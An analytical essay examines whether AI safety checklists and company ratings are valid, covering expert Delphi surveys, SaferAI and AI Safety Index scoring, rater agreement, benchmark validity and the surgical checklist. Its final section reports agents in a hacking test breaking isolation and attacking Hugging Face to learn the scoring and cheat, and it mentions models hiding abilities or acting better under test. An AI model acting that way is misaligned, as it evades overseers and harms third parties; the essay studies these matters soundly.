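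Environmental harm was nevertheless one of the five risks that stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe even after "pragmatic mitigations". People who choose to study a danger may rate it higher than others would, as the vascular surgeons did with their own operations. The group of judges also differs from risk to risk, so a ranking of the 24 risks partly reflects who rated each one.

The question about top concerns offers a rough check on the severity ranking, because all 272 experts saw all 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and dangerous capabilities were in the top five for both severity and concern. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five for severity only. Overreliance on AI came 20th for severity but eighth for concern. Some of these differences may reflect the severity scale rather than the experts, but a developer who copied the severity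 ranking into a checklist would give overreliance much less attention than the panel as a whole seemed to want.

The order of the five most severe risks means little, because they scored 3.49, 3.49, 3.49, 3.47 and 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 5.

### A strict rule for some of the ratings

For vulnerability and responsibility, Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as consensus only if at least 90% of answers fell within one point of the median and more than 60% fell exactly on it. That is demanding on a five-point scale. However, their supplementary file gives the 60% threshold as 50%. In a group of 34, an item with 18, 19 or 20 people on the median would meet the 50% threshold but not the 60% one.

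The rule also makes consensus easier to reach at the ends of the scale. When the median is 5, at least half the group must have chosen 5, so the second condition is nearly met automatically. But a median of 3 is possible when only a fifth of the group chose 3 and the rest split evenly above and below. Saeri and colleagues found consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings and 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. Their conclusion that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable is probably true, since the 90% condition is harder to meet at the ends of the scale, but part of the gap comes from the rule.

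For severity, the study applied no consensus rule and published average ratings. Each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, which was a sensible way to let them express uncertainty. The study's best-known result is that experts, on average, gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. This is not a consensus, and Saeri and colleagues say the experts diverged sharply on how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

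"Catastrophic" also covered outcomes as different as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses and the worldwide collapse of democracy. Two experts could both answer 15% while one imagined a pandemic and the other imagined large losses from cybercrime. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01 to 0.35% by 2030, but for a much higher threshold of around 800 million deaths, so the figures don't contradict each other.

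The feedback was better than in many Delphi studies. Panelists saw charts of the group's answers and other experts' written reasons, under an AI-written summary. But in later rounds, the survey filled in each person's earlier answers. This saved time but made it easier to keep an old answer than to reconsider it, so stable ratings are weaker evidence of settled opinion than they appear.

### The risk that did not fit the scale

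AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could be harmed, was one of the 24 risks, and 48 experts declared expertise in it. But the severity scale listed ten kinds of harm, such as deaths, property damage and loss of privacy, and none could happen to an AI system. For this risk, experts had to use the column on human and civil rights and adjust it. Several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. When asked who was responsible for the risk, some thought about harm to AI systems and others about harm to people.

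Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their main figures, published the ratings in the supplementary material and warned readers not to take the low scores as a sign that the risk is unimportant. They were right to do this, and few research teams volunteer that one of their questions failed. The Index, SaferAI's criteria and the EU Code's list of four risks all lack an item on AI welfare, and the low MIT rating does not justify leaving it out.

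However, they did not apply this decision to the abstract, which still states that experts gave *all 24* risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe. One of the 24 is AI welfare, so the claim should cover only 23.

The problem behind this failure may also have affected, to a lesser degree, risks that stayed in the figures. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts could picture the thresholds more easily for security threats than for gradual social change. If so, risks such as the devaluation of human work may have scored low because experts had some trouble picturing what reaching the thresholds would look like.

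### Rating risks and choosing safeguards

The MIT study can help a checklist team decide which hazards its blueprint should cover, but not which items to include, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts which safeguards work. They asked them to imagine that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", and the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities then fell from 21.5% to 12%. Each expert had to imagine what those efforts would be. One might have thought of outside testing and another of export controls, so the drop is not evidence that either works.

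*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a guide to study designs, says that a Delphi study supports a claim about expert consensus "and nothing stronger". It adds that researchers' most common mistake is presenting consensus as proof that something works. A company that advertised its safeguards as "validated by 272 experts" would be making this mistake and also misreporting the consensus, since the 272 experts never rated any safeguards.

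A newer project, Evals-consensus, does cover practices, namely how researchers should run and report AI evaluations, the tests that many checklist items depend on. According to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), it follows a preregistered Delphi protocol and draws on people from government, industry, universities and evaluation practice. If the protocol sets a consensus threshold, preregistration prevents organisers from choosing one after seeing the votes. The digest also invited readers to volunteer, so the panel may have the same excess of enthusiasts as MIT's.

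Its items are better sourced than those in either survey. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a preregistered review that began with 748 papers and kept 52. Two reviewers extracted 730 recommendations and sorted them with very high agreement, and the review informed the Delphi. Anyone can therefore trace an item to the literature, although an important step that none of the 52 papers mentions would be missing from the recommendations.

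Reuel and colleagues also used the review to build a reporting tool, but left out most decisions that are rarely published, such as pilot runs and commitments made before testing starts. This was reasonable, because evaluators rarely fill in forms that ask for extra work. But a hurried pilot can ruin a safety test, and a Delphi panel can require a pilot even if no one publishes the results. Groups could easily disagree about this requirement, since an auditor may insist on a pilot that a company with a launch date doesn't think is worth a week's work.

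Medicine has a more developed example in FUTURE-AI, a guideline for trustworthy AI in health care that Karim Lekadir and colleagues published in 2025. A consortium of 117 experts from 50 countries used a modified Delphi process to agree on 30 practices. They marked each as "recommended" or "highly recommended", with separate ratings for early research and for tools ready for use on patients. This comes closer to Lawshe's question than the three AI exercises do, because it separates good practices from the most important ones and ties the answer to a decision. The narrower subject helps, since doctors largely agree on what a diagnostic tool is for. But the consortium both wrote and approved the practices, so its agreement, too, is weak evidence that the list is complete.

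### The same people on several panels

Agreement between these exercises is less convincing because some of the same people worked on them. Schuett led both surveys and co-wrote the rubric for grading safety frameworks. Robert Trager, who graded companies for the AI Safety Index, co-wrote the thresholds survey. Stuart Russell, another Index reviewer, gave feedback on that survey, as did Siméon Campos, whose paper supplied SaferAI's 65 criteria. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI and David Manheim co-wrote the MIT study. Manheim also co-wrote *Evaluation Cards* and discussed the evaluation consensus project in Future of Life Institute's *Why AI evaluations are broken and how to fix them*.

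This is not improper, since the field is small and these people know it well. But if the Index, SaferAI's criteria and a survey all support the same practice, they are not three independent pieces of evidence for it.

If the errors of any two experts correlate at only 0.1, the earlier formula for effective sample size makes the 51 respondents of 2023 equivalent to 8.5 independent experts, the 166 in the thresholds survey to 9.5 and the 272 on the MIT panel to 9.7, so a panel more than five times as large adds the equivalent of about one person. The organisers of the next panel would probably gain more from adding a few dozen nurses, fraud investigators and security engineers who have never worked with any of these groups than from adding another 200 specialists in AI risk.

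## Can the items be scored consistently, and do they keep their meaning once developers prepare for them?

Experts can agree that an item belongs on a checklist and still disagree about whether a company satisfies it. For example, the item might be "An outside body tested the model before release", and a company's safety framework might say that it "may invite" outside experts to test new models. One scorer could give half the marks because the company has thought about outside testing, while another gives a tenth of the marks because it has promised nothing. If the company changes "may" to "will" a year later, both scorers could give it high marks for the new wording, even though the same consultant runs the same tests as before.

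### How the two ratings handle disagreement

On SaferAI's scale, a company gets 25% for partially addressing a criterion and 50% for moderately addressing it, and Stelling and colleagues admit that the boundary between the two is not always sharp. The team reviewed and revised each researcher's first scores until few disagreements remained, which probably caught many slips. But reviewers who see a colleague's score can easily accept it because it looks reasonable, a risk they would avoid by scoring the document independently.

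A few borderline scores can change the ranking. An average criterion counts for about 1.5% of the total, so raising a company's score on one criterion from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 points. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind, and three such changes in Google DeepMind's favor would have reversed their order. Two other ratings, the AI Safety Index and AI Lab Watch, put Google DeepMind ahead. The difference may arise because Stelling and colleagues focused on written commitments, as they argue, but three borderline scores could also explain it.

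The Future of Life Institute lets the Index's reviewers choose their own weights, so two reviewers can agree about every indicator and still give different grades. Suppose both think a company deserves a B on two indicators and a D on two others. A reviewer who puts 70% of the weight on the stronger pair gives the company 2.4, a C+, while one who puts 70% on the weaker pair gives it 1.6, a D+. Their average is 2.0, the same as if both had given a C. Because individual grades are confidential, readers can't tell whether the reviewers gave the same grade or different ones.

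The reviewers' comments show that some disagreements were real. Some reviewers found little to evaluate about governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that there were no reports of these companies retaliating against whistleblowers.

### What an agreement coefficient would add

Neither Stelling and colleagues nor the Institute give an agreement coefficient in their accounts of how scoring worked. One option for the Index is Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle ordered grades and reviewers who skip some domains:

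α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the grades are evenly spaced, observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two reviewers' grades for the same company. Expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two grades in the whole set. In this invented example, each cell shows the grades from two reviewers:

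| | Company 1 | Company 2 | Company 3 | Company 4 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied companies | B, C | C, C | D, D | F, D | 0.71 |
| Similar companies | C, D | C, C | D, D | D, C | 0.13 |

The reviewers disagree equally often and by the same amount in both rows. Alpha is much lower in the second row because the companies are so alike that the disagreements hide any differences between them. The Index could have the opposite problem because its companies range from a C+ to an F. Reviewers could reach a high alpha by agreeing that Anthropic does better than Mistral, even if they couldn't tell Anthropic and OpenAI apart. A second alpha for just the three leading companies would help test this, though only roughly with so few companies.

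The Institute already has the grades it needs to calculate a coefficient of agreement between reviewers, and could publish it without naming any of them. By contrast, *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes a panel that rated commercial AI platforms, but the organisers did not keep individual scores and so could not calculate agreement. SaferAI would need a second researcher to score the frameworks independently before any discussion, because a coefficient calculated afterwards would be close to 1 whatever the researchers had first thought.

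Even a small test of scoring consistency is informative because it gives readers a figure to question. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a rubric for research papers on AI safety and had a second coder apply it to three of them. The coders agreed on 20 of 24 scores, with a weighted kappa of 0.79. However, Navaie's own team did the coding, and 24 scores leave a lot of uncertainty.

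### Facts and judgments

*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 (47%) reported no agreement statistic corrected for chance. Caban and three language models each coded every paper, and their agreement on which statistic, if any, a paper reported had an alpha of 0.83.

The 47% may include papers where rater agreement didn't apply. Five of the 55 papers involved no rating at all, and if all five are among the 26, the share falls to 21 of 50, or 42%. Others scored agents with a fixed rule, such as whether their code passed a set of tests, so there was no second rater to compare. Caban's broader claim, that about 80% of the papers used an unsuitable statistic, reported one incompletely or had none, is weaker because the four coders' estimates ranged from 61 to 84% and their agreement was low (alpha = 0.55). Caban also picked papers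 to illustrate different kinds of failure, so neither figure describes the whole field.

The gap between those two alphas matters more for checklists than either percentage. The coders could reliably find a statistic printed in a paper, but they often disagreed about whether it suited the study. Similarly, scorers will agree more often on whether a company has a policy than on whether the policy is good. A team that drops items with low agreement may therefore end up with a consistent checklist of superficial questions.

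Questions about quality can be very hard to score. Caban cites a study by Jafari and colleagues in which three certified psychiatrists rated AI responses about mental health. Their agreement, measured by a related coefficient that also has a maximum of 1, was between 0.09 and 0.30. In such cases, Caban advises defining the construct better instead of accepting a lower standard. For scores that decide whether a company may release a model, Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.80, which is a convention but a reasonable one for such an important decision.

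### Contesting a published score

SaferAI's best defence of its scores is that it publishes the reasoning behind them. Each of the 780 scores comes with quotations from the company's framework, an explanation and suggestions for improvement, which together run to more than 100,000 words. A company that loses marks can look up the reason and dispute it, which it couldn't do if SaferAI published only a reliability coefficient.

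Outsiders can use this material to find questionable scores. Google DeepMind received 75%, the highest score of any company, for monitoring whether its safeguards still work. The score is supported by a quotation that safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary". Under SaferAI's rules, discretionary language lowers a score, and Stelling and colleagues cite this phrase when explaining why Google DeepMind finished behind Meta. The score may be defensible, but 75% is meant for a thorough approach with only minor gaps.

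Readers can also catch simpler errors. Five of the eight governance scores quoted in the assessment's discussion differ from those in its results table. G42, for example, scores 42% in one and 38% in the other. The higher figures may come from an earlier round of scoring.

A coefficient is still needed even when the reasons for scores are published. Companies have a motive to contest low scores, but few people will bother to contest high ones, so corrections could push scores upwards. The Index is also harder to challenge than SaferAI's assessment. The Institute publishes the evidence and some of the reviewers' comments, but not the individual grades or the weights behind them, so a company can show that a fact is wrong but can't work out how much the error affected its score.

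### Consistent scores that are wrong

Software can avoid disagreement between scorers by applying the same rule every time, but the rule may be wrong. In Caban's example, a program checks answers about the capital of France by searching for "Paris", so it would always accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found several errors of this kind in their own software while auditing five safety benchmarks on two small language models. They edited the questions and checked whether scores changed only when the meaning did. The table shows five of the errors.

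| Fault | Apparent result | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to answer labels never reached the scoring program | Superficial changes made no difference | The program scored identical questions |
| The program could read only 44% of one model's answers | The model was usually wrong | The program marked the other 56% wrong |
| The answer key for a stereotyping test was reversed | The model was 99% fair | The model nearly always preferred the stereotype |
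| Correct answers always came first | The model had a perfect score | Favouring the first option was enough to score well |
| The program looked only at the 50 likeliest next words | Superficial changes made no difference | Neither permitted answer was usually among the 50, so the program used a default |

All five faults had produced believable numbers. The team introduced the last one while repairing the first, and noticed it only by inspecting the model's raw probabilities.

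None of the ten benchmark-model pairs reached "confirmatory" status, the highest in the audit. None could have, because a pair had to pass six checks and two of them were still only proposals, so this result isn't evidence about whether the benchmarks are valid. The faults are better evidence, since they show that an audit can fail without any sign of it in the published figures. With one team, two models and 200 questions per benchmark, Li and colleagues can't say how common such faults are, and their study doesn't show that the benchmarks in the Index have them.

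### Commitments and their quality

SaferAI scores the presence of a commitment and not its quality, so a company can score well for promising outside audits that it could pass with safeguards that don't work. Anthropic scored 75% for promising roughly annual third-party reviews, although its framework limited them to procedural compliance. G42 scored 90% for annual audits of whether it follows its own framework.

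On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers the leading developers. Those companies may have good ideas for the leaders to copy. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that they may be under less pressure to carry out what they write, which would make promises easier to make.

A score can also be too low, because a company may do more than it publishes. Stelling and colleagues respond that companies should document these practices publicly, which is a fair standard if the aim is accountability.

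The Index handles whistleblowing better, with separate indicators for whether the policy is public, how good it is and how the company has treated people who speak up. Meta's policy was reasonable, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other cases. A single item on whether Meta had a policy would have missed this. Outside testing could be split into three items in the same way: whether the company promises it, whether the testers are competent and independent, and whether they finished before release. The last two would often require evidence from inside the company.

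### Averages and minimums

Even accurate scores can mislead once someone averages them. These are SaferAI's scores for six companies, in per cent:

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Governance | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 20 | 11 |
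| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 7 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 | 11 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 | 5 |

xAI and NVIDIA have the same average, but xAI scored only 5% for risk treatment, which includes security and safeguards. A rule requiring at least 10% in every dimension would fail xAI and Microsoft and pass the other four. Ranking companies by their lowest score would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic.

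Averaging has a similar effect in the Index. Anthropic's overall score is 2.66, with a D+ for existential safety. An F in that domain would have lowered its overall score by less than 0.3 and still left it with a C+. All nine companies would fail if the Institute required at least a C in every domain, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would pass if it required at least a D.

A weakness of minimum rules is that one mistaken score can decide the result. For example, a company might deserve exactly a C, or 2.0, in all six domains, while each domain score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The errors mostly cancel out in the average, which has a standard deviation of only 0.12. But the lowest of the six scores would typically be about 1.6, a D+, so the company would usually fail a rule requiring a C in every domain. Scoring therefore has to be more reliable under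 a minimum rule than under an average.

The choice should depend on whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Good documentation can't replace protection against theft, so a minimum makes sense there. For some items that are alternatives to each other, SaferAI counts only the higher score, so a company can get full marks for rigorous evaluation whether it does the work itself or hires outsiders.

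### Writing for the rubric

Once a grade affects a company's reputation or its right to sell a product, the company has a reason to raise the grade even if safety doesn't improve. Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable when people treat it as a target. Published criteria make it easier to improve safety, but also easier to write a document that makes a company look safe. A company could reach SaferAI's peer ceiling of 51% by copying its competitors' best commitments on paper, without changing any of its tests.

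There is little direct evidence that companies write their frameworks to suit the rubric. SaferAI's help with G42's framework could mean that G42 knew what the scorers wanted, or only that it got good advice. Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks during the assessment, and the revisions lowered their scores on several criteria, which would be surprising if they were writing for the rubric.

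Navaie proposes several ways to make empty compliance riskier, including random spot checks, independent tests of claims chosen by lottery, and a public channel for reporting errors. If an auditor has a 10% chance of checking each claim, a company that fakes five claims has a 41% chance of getting caught, and one that fakes 20 has an 88% chance. These figures assume that the auditor recognises a fake, which is much easier for a missing test report than for a badly designed test.

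Items about a model's behaviour also have a problem because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

### Commitments that change after scoring

A score applies only to the version of a document that the scorer read. In its February 2025 framework, xAI committed to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases and to have outsiders test its safeguards. By August, the wording on law enforcement had become "may notify", and the commitment to outside testing was gone. An earlier draft had also set specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack abilities, and the final version left the limits out.

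Google DeepMind made similar changes. One of its thresholds had referred to AI "substantially accelerating" research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate. The next version compared progress with unspecified "historical rates", which makes it harder for an outsider to tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

Some revisions reflect better knowledge, and companies need to be able to correct early mistakes in their frameworks. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, it published lengthy reasons, which readers can judge even if they find them unconvincing. Stelling and colleagues found no comparable explanation for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. They rescored both companies, but anyone still quoting the old scores would credit the companies with promises they have withdrawn.

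A change in how companies are rated can also look like a change in a company. OpenAI's grade in the Index's tables fell from a C+ to a C between the last two editions, missing a C+ by 0.02. In the same period, the Institute added two indicators and a reviewer. Regrading OpenAI's earlier evidence with the new indicators and panel would show how much of the fall came from changes at OpenAI.

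## Do the systems and companies that pass turn out to be safer?

Nobody knows yet. The organisations that rate AI developers do not seem to have compared their scores with the harm each developer later caused, and most of the ratings are too new for that comparison. The evidence so far comes from hiring tests and surgery, from comparisons between AI ratings, and from one serious incident in July 2026.

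Expert endorsement of a checklist is a different kind of evidence from a record of predicting outcomes, because experts give it before there are any outcomes to check. A driver licensing office, for example, could ask fifty instructors whether each question on its theory exam belongs there. It could also follow 10,000 new drivers for five years and count their crashes. The instructors might all rightly approve a question about stopping distances, but if every candidate gets it right, it can't predict who will crash. A candidate's age would predict crashes fairly well, though no instructor would call it a driving skill.

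The same can happen with AI. If every leading developer tests its models for dangerous capabilities, a checklist item about such tests can't separate the safer developers from the rest, even if the item is essential.

### Evidence from hiring tests

Employers can ask experts to rate a hiring test and later compare those ratings with how the people they hired perform. In 1990, Carrier, Dalessio and Brown made this kind of comparison for structured interviews with prospective life insurance agents. They found that experts' ratings of the questions only partly matched how well the answers predicted success.

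In a 2009 article, *Content Validation Is Useful for Many Things, but Validity Isn't One of Them*, Kevin Murphy argued that a test that doesn't resemble the job can predict performance about as well as one that does. His reason was that people who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on others, a pattern called the "positive manifold". In another paper that year, Murphy, Dzieweczynski and Zhang showed that sets of tests that matched a job poorly could predict performance nearly as well as sets that matched it closely.

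Suppose an employer has two sets of five tests, one that matches the job and one that doesn't, and any two of the ten tests correlate at 0.6. The two total scores then correlate at 3/3.4, or 0.88, by the same formula as Cronbach's alpha with k = 5 and r = 0.6. If the matching set correlates with job performance at 0.50, and the other set predicts performance only through its overlap with the matching set, the other set still correlates with performance at 0.44.

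AI developers resemble job applicants in that those who do well on one measure tend to do well on others. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies for SaferAI, and the correlations between the four dimensions are all positive and average 0.60. If SaferAI dropped governance, the companies' new scores would correlate with their old ones at 0.96, partly because three-quarters of the content would be the same. Even so, a rating could lose a quarter of its subject and still put companies in nearly the same order.

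Murphy's argument is about choosing between candidates, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs to know whether this developer has missed anything important. An otherwise careful company that forgot to protect its model against theft would still rank near the top.

### Outcomes too rare to count

Content evidence also matters more when the outcome is rare or catastrophic. The managers of a swimming pool can't wait for enough drownings to learn whether their lifeguard test predicts successful rescues, so they have to rely on people who know what a rescue involves.

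Suppose nine AI companies go five years without causing a catastrophe. If each had a 6% chance of causing one every year, there would still be about a 6% chance of none of them causing one in that time (0.94 to the power of 45). Five years without a catastrophe therefore couldn't confidently rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable, let alone show which of the nine companies was safest.

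Researchers can instead study smaller incidents, such as a model getting out of its test environment. These are more common, but they may have different causes from the disaster people fear most. For example, a filter might prevent most of a company's minor incidents but do nothing to stop a model that hides its abilities.

This is a good reason to use expert judgment, but it doesn't make the judgment accurate. Experts on events that have never happened get very little feedback on their mistakes.

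### One surgical checklist, two results

The best-studied safety checklist is the World Health Organization's list for surgery. The operating team confirms its 19 items aloud in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, known allergies, antibiotics and a count of needles and sponges.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients at eight hospitals before and after staff began using the checklist. Deaths and complications both fell sharply. Five years later, David Urbach and colleagues studied hospitals in Ontario, which had made surgical checklists mandatory, and found no significant change in deaths or complications.

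| | Eight-hospital study (2009) | Ontario study (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101 |
| Operations | 7,688 | About 216,000 |
| Introduction | Local leader, training and feedback | Province-wide requirement |
| Deaths, before and after | 1.5%, 0.8% | 0.71%, 0.65% |
| Complications, before and after | 11.0%, 7.0% | 3.86%, 3.82% |

One likely reason for the difference is that the eight hospitals had much more help. Each had a local investigator in charge and the support of its management. The researchers told the local teams where their hospital's practice was weak, sent a training video and visited every site. Ontario mainly required its hospitals to use a checklist and report how often they did. The hospitals reported using it almost every time, but the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape suspected that many teams weren't really using it.

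The eight hospitals also had more room to improve. Before the study, none held formal team briefings, and staff completed all six tracked safety steps for only 34.2% of patients. Their death rate was about twice Ontario's. At the four hospitals in high-income countries, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance.

Some of the improvement may have been unrelated to the items. The study had no comparison hospitals, and its data collectors watched more than a third of the operations. The share of patients who received all six steps rose by 22.5 percentage points, while complications fell by 4.0 points. If those steps alone explained the fall, the complication rate among the additional patients who received all six must have dropped by about 18 points (4.0/0.225), more than the original rate of 11%. This check is rough, because those patients may have been at unusually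 high risk and others may have gained some of the steps without getting all six. But better teamwork, untracked items, or other changes at the hospitals probably contributed.

The Ontario study's results are compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase, so they don't prove that checklists are useless. A 20% reduction would have meant about 150 fewer deaths in the three months after the hospitals adopted their checklists. The results do rule out anything close to the halving of the death rate at the eight hospitals.

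Later research is also mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, includes an American study in which the death rate went from 0.9% to 1.0%. Infections in that study fell significantly in only one of seven kinds of surgery, and there is a 30% chance of at least one such result among seven by luck alone. In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) examined three meta-analyses that all linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications. But most of the underlying studies were observational, and he rated confidence in the results "critically low". The checklist probably helps when teams use it properly, but it is hard to say by how much.

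The surgical example matters for AI because much the same items produced very different results in Ontario and in the eight-hospital programme. A panel of surgeons could have given the list a perfect content validity index, and the index would have been the same in both settings. Laws that require AI developers to follow a checklist resemble Ontario's mandate more than the eight-hospital programme. AI checklists are also one step further from the outcome, because many of their items concern whether a policy exists, while the surgical items concern what staff do for the patient.

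### Do the AI ratings agree?

When there are no outcomes to compare a score with, researchers can check how it relates to other scores. Measures of the same thing should agree (convergent evidence), and they should agree less with measures of different things (discriminant evidence). If two safety ratings agree closely with each other but just as closely with a ranking of companies by size, their agreement is weaker evidence that they measure safety.

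SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a rating by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The two ratings' percentages measure different things, so Google DeepMind's matching scores are a coincidence, and the useful comparison is between companies within each rating. Meta is about level with Google DeepMind in SaferAI's rating and far behind it in AI Lab Watch.

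Stelling and colleagues reply that the ratings complement each other. Meta's safety framework has firmer commitments on risk modelling and monitoring models after release, while the other ratings also count things like safety research and model cards.

This explanation is reasonable, but if the ratings measure different things, their agreement about Anthropic can't confirm that either one measures safety. The explanation may also be incomplete. The AI Safety Index has a separate grade for safety frameworks, which uses SaferAI's own indicators, and its reviewers also put Google DeepMind (C) ahead of Meta (C-) there. This suggests that different judges might disagree even about the same kind of document, although the comparison is imperfect because both companies updated their frameworks between the two assessments.

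SaferAI and the Index largely agree. Five companies appear in both, and the two ratings put them in the same order except for Meta and Google DeepMind. Two random orderings of five companies would match that closely only about 4% of the time. But the ratings share indicators, and the Future of Life Institute also uses AI Lab Watch's tracking of safety research in the Index, so some of the agreement comes from this overlap. Ranking the five companies by how much they publish might also produce a similar order.

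### What the benchmarks measure

Benchmarks offer a better test, because researchers can run dozens of them on dozens of models. But the benchmarks themselves also need testing. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the benchmark papers (78.2%) defined what the benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including those of alignment concepts such as "harmlessness".

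Developers also often choose questions poorly. About one benchmark in eight relied entirely on data that was easy to get, and only 17.1% used any random sampling. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it would handle larger numbers.

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting. Such a comparison can help show whether scores predict what happens in use, but it doesn't record harm. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately (an average kappa of 0.52).

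In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of the benchmarks for the main analysis. They grouped the benchmarks by what each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, bias or refusal of harmful requests. Then they checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks in different groups did.

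The safety benchmarks often failed the first check. Correlations among refusal benchmarks, among bias benchmarks and among benchmarks for detecting unsafe content were frequently close to zero or negative, so a developer could choose whichever bias benchmark made its model look best. The capability benchmarks failed the second check, since reasoning tests correlated about as strongly with knowledge tests as with each other.

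Weak agreement is not always a fault, because the parts of a formative concept need not correlate. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs. Two bias benchmarks could both be valid if one tests hiring decisions and the other tests jokes, but "bias" would then be too broad a name for either score.

A more serious problem is that a developer could raise a model's score on BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, by making the model better at reasoning without reducing its bias. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracks other bias benchmarks.

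BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model. BBQ is also part of Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark, which the Index uses as one of its indicators of current harms.

The scoring method also had a surprisingly large effect. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge tended to agree with one another whatever they were meant to measure, which psychometricians would call construct-irrelevant variance. When Desai and colleagues compared these benchmarks with all the others, sharing a judge strongly predicted agreement, and measuring the same concept no longer predicted it at all.

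The results were as expected for one pair of concepts, refusal and over-refusal. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks test whether it also turns down harmless ones. Models that did well on the first tended to do badly on the second, so the two kinds of test measure different things. A model that refused everything would score well on a checklist that included only refusal benchmarks.

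Earlier studies also raised the worry that safety scores partly measure capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues found that many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with models' general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. Developers have long since replaced the models in that study. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) found a related problem in another set of benchmark results: the "capabilities" that standard statistical methods extracted often stood in for model size. In Desai and colleagues' newer data, benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour are still more closely linked to capability than to one another.

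Neither Desai and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues compared scores with harm in actual use. A safety benchmark that tracks capability might predict some harms well if more capable models make fewer dangerous mistakes, but it would be a poor guide to harms that only a capable model can cause.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The Index, which stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment with a C+, the same grade Anthropic and Google DeepMind received. Five weeks after that date, OpenAI's agents began the activity that led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

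According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and many had impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mainly blames an internal research model that the company was running with reduced safeguards.

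Several of the Index's indicators are relevant, but they would have given an outsider only limited warning.

| Indicator | What it could have revealed |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | That the models could hack, but not that they would attack a company without instructions |
| External testing before release | Little, because OpenAI did not plan to release the main model involved |
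| Risk treatment, in the safety framework | What OpenAI had promised about containing its models |
| Internal monitoring and control | Whether OpenAI could detect and stop misbehaviour by models in internal use |
| Major safety incidents | Earlier incidents, if the public knew about them |

The closest match is internal monitoring and control, which belongs to the existential safety domain and did not count toward OpenAI's first place in risk assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic both got a D+ in that domain, and the other seven companies did worse. OpenAI's grade was therefore a warning about the whole industry rather than about OpenAI in particular.

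The Index's written comments were more informative than its grades. Its reviewers noted that outsiders had finished testing an OpenAI model only "after some period of broad internal use", and the Index recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand. But the risk-assessment domain covers each company's current flagship models, so its grade did not cover an unreleased research model.

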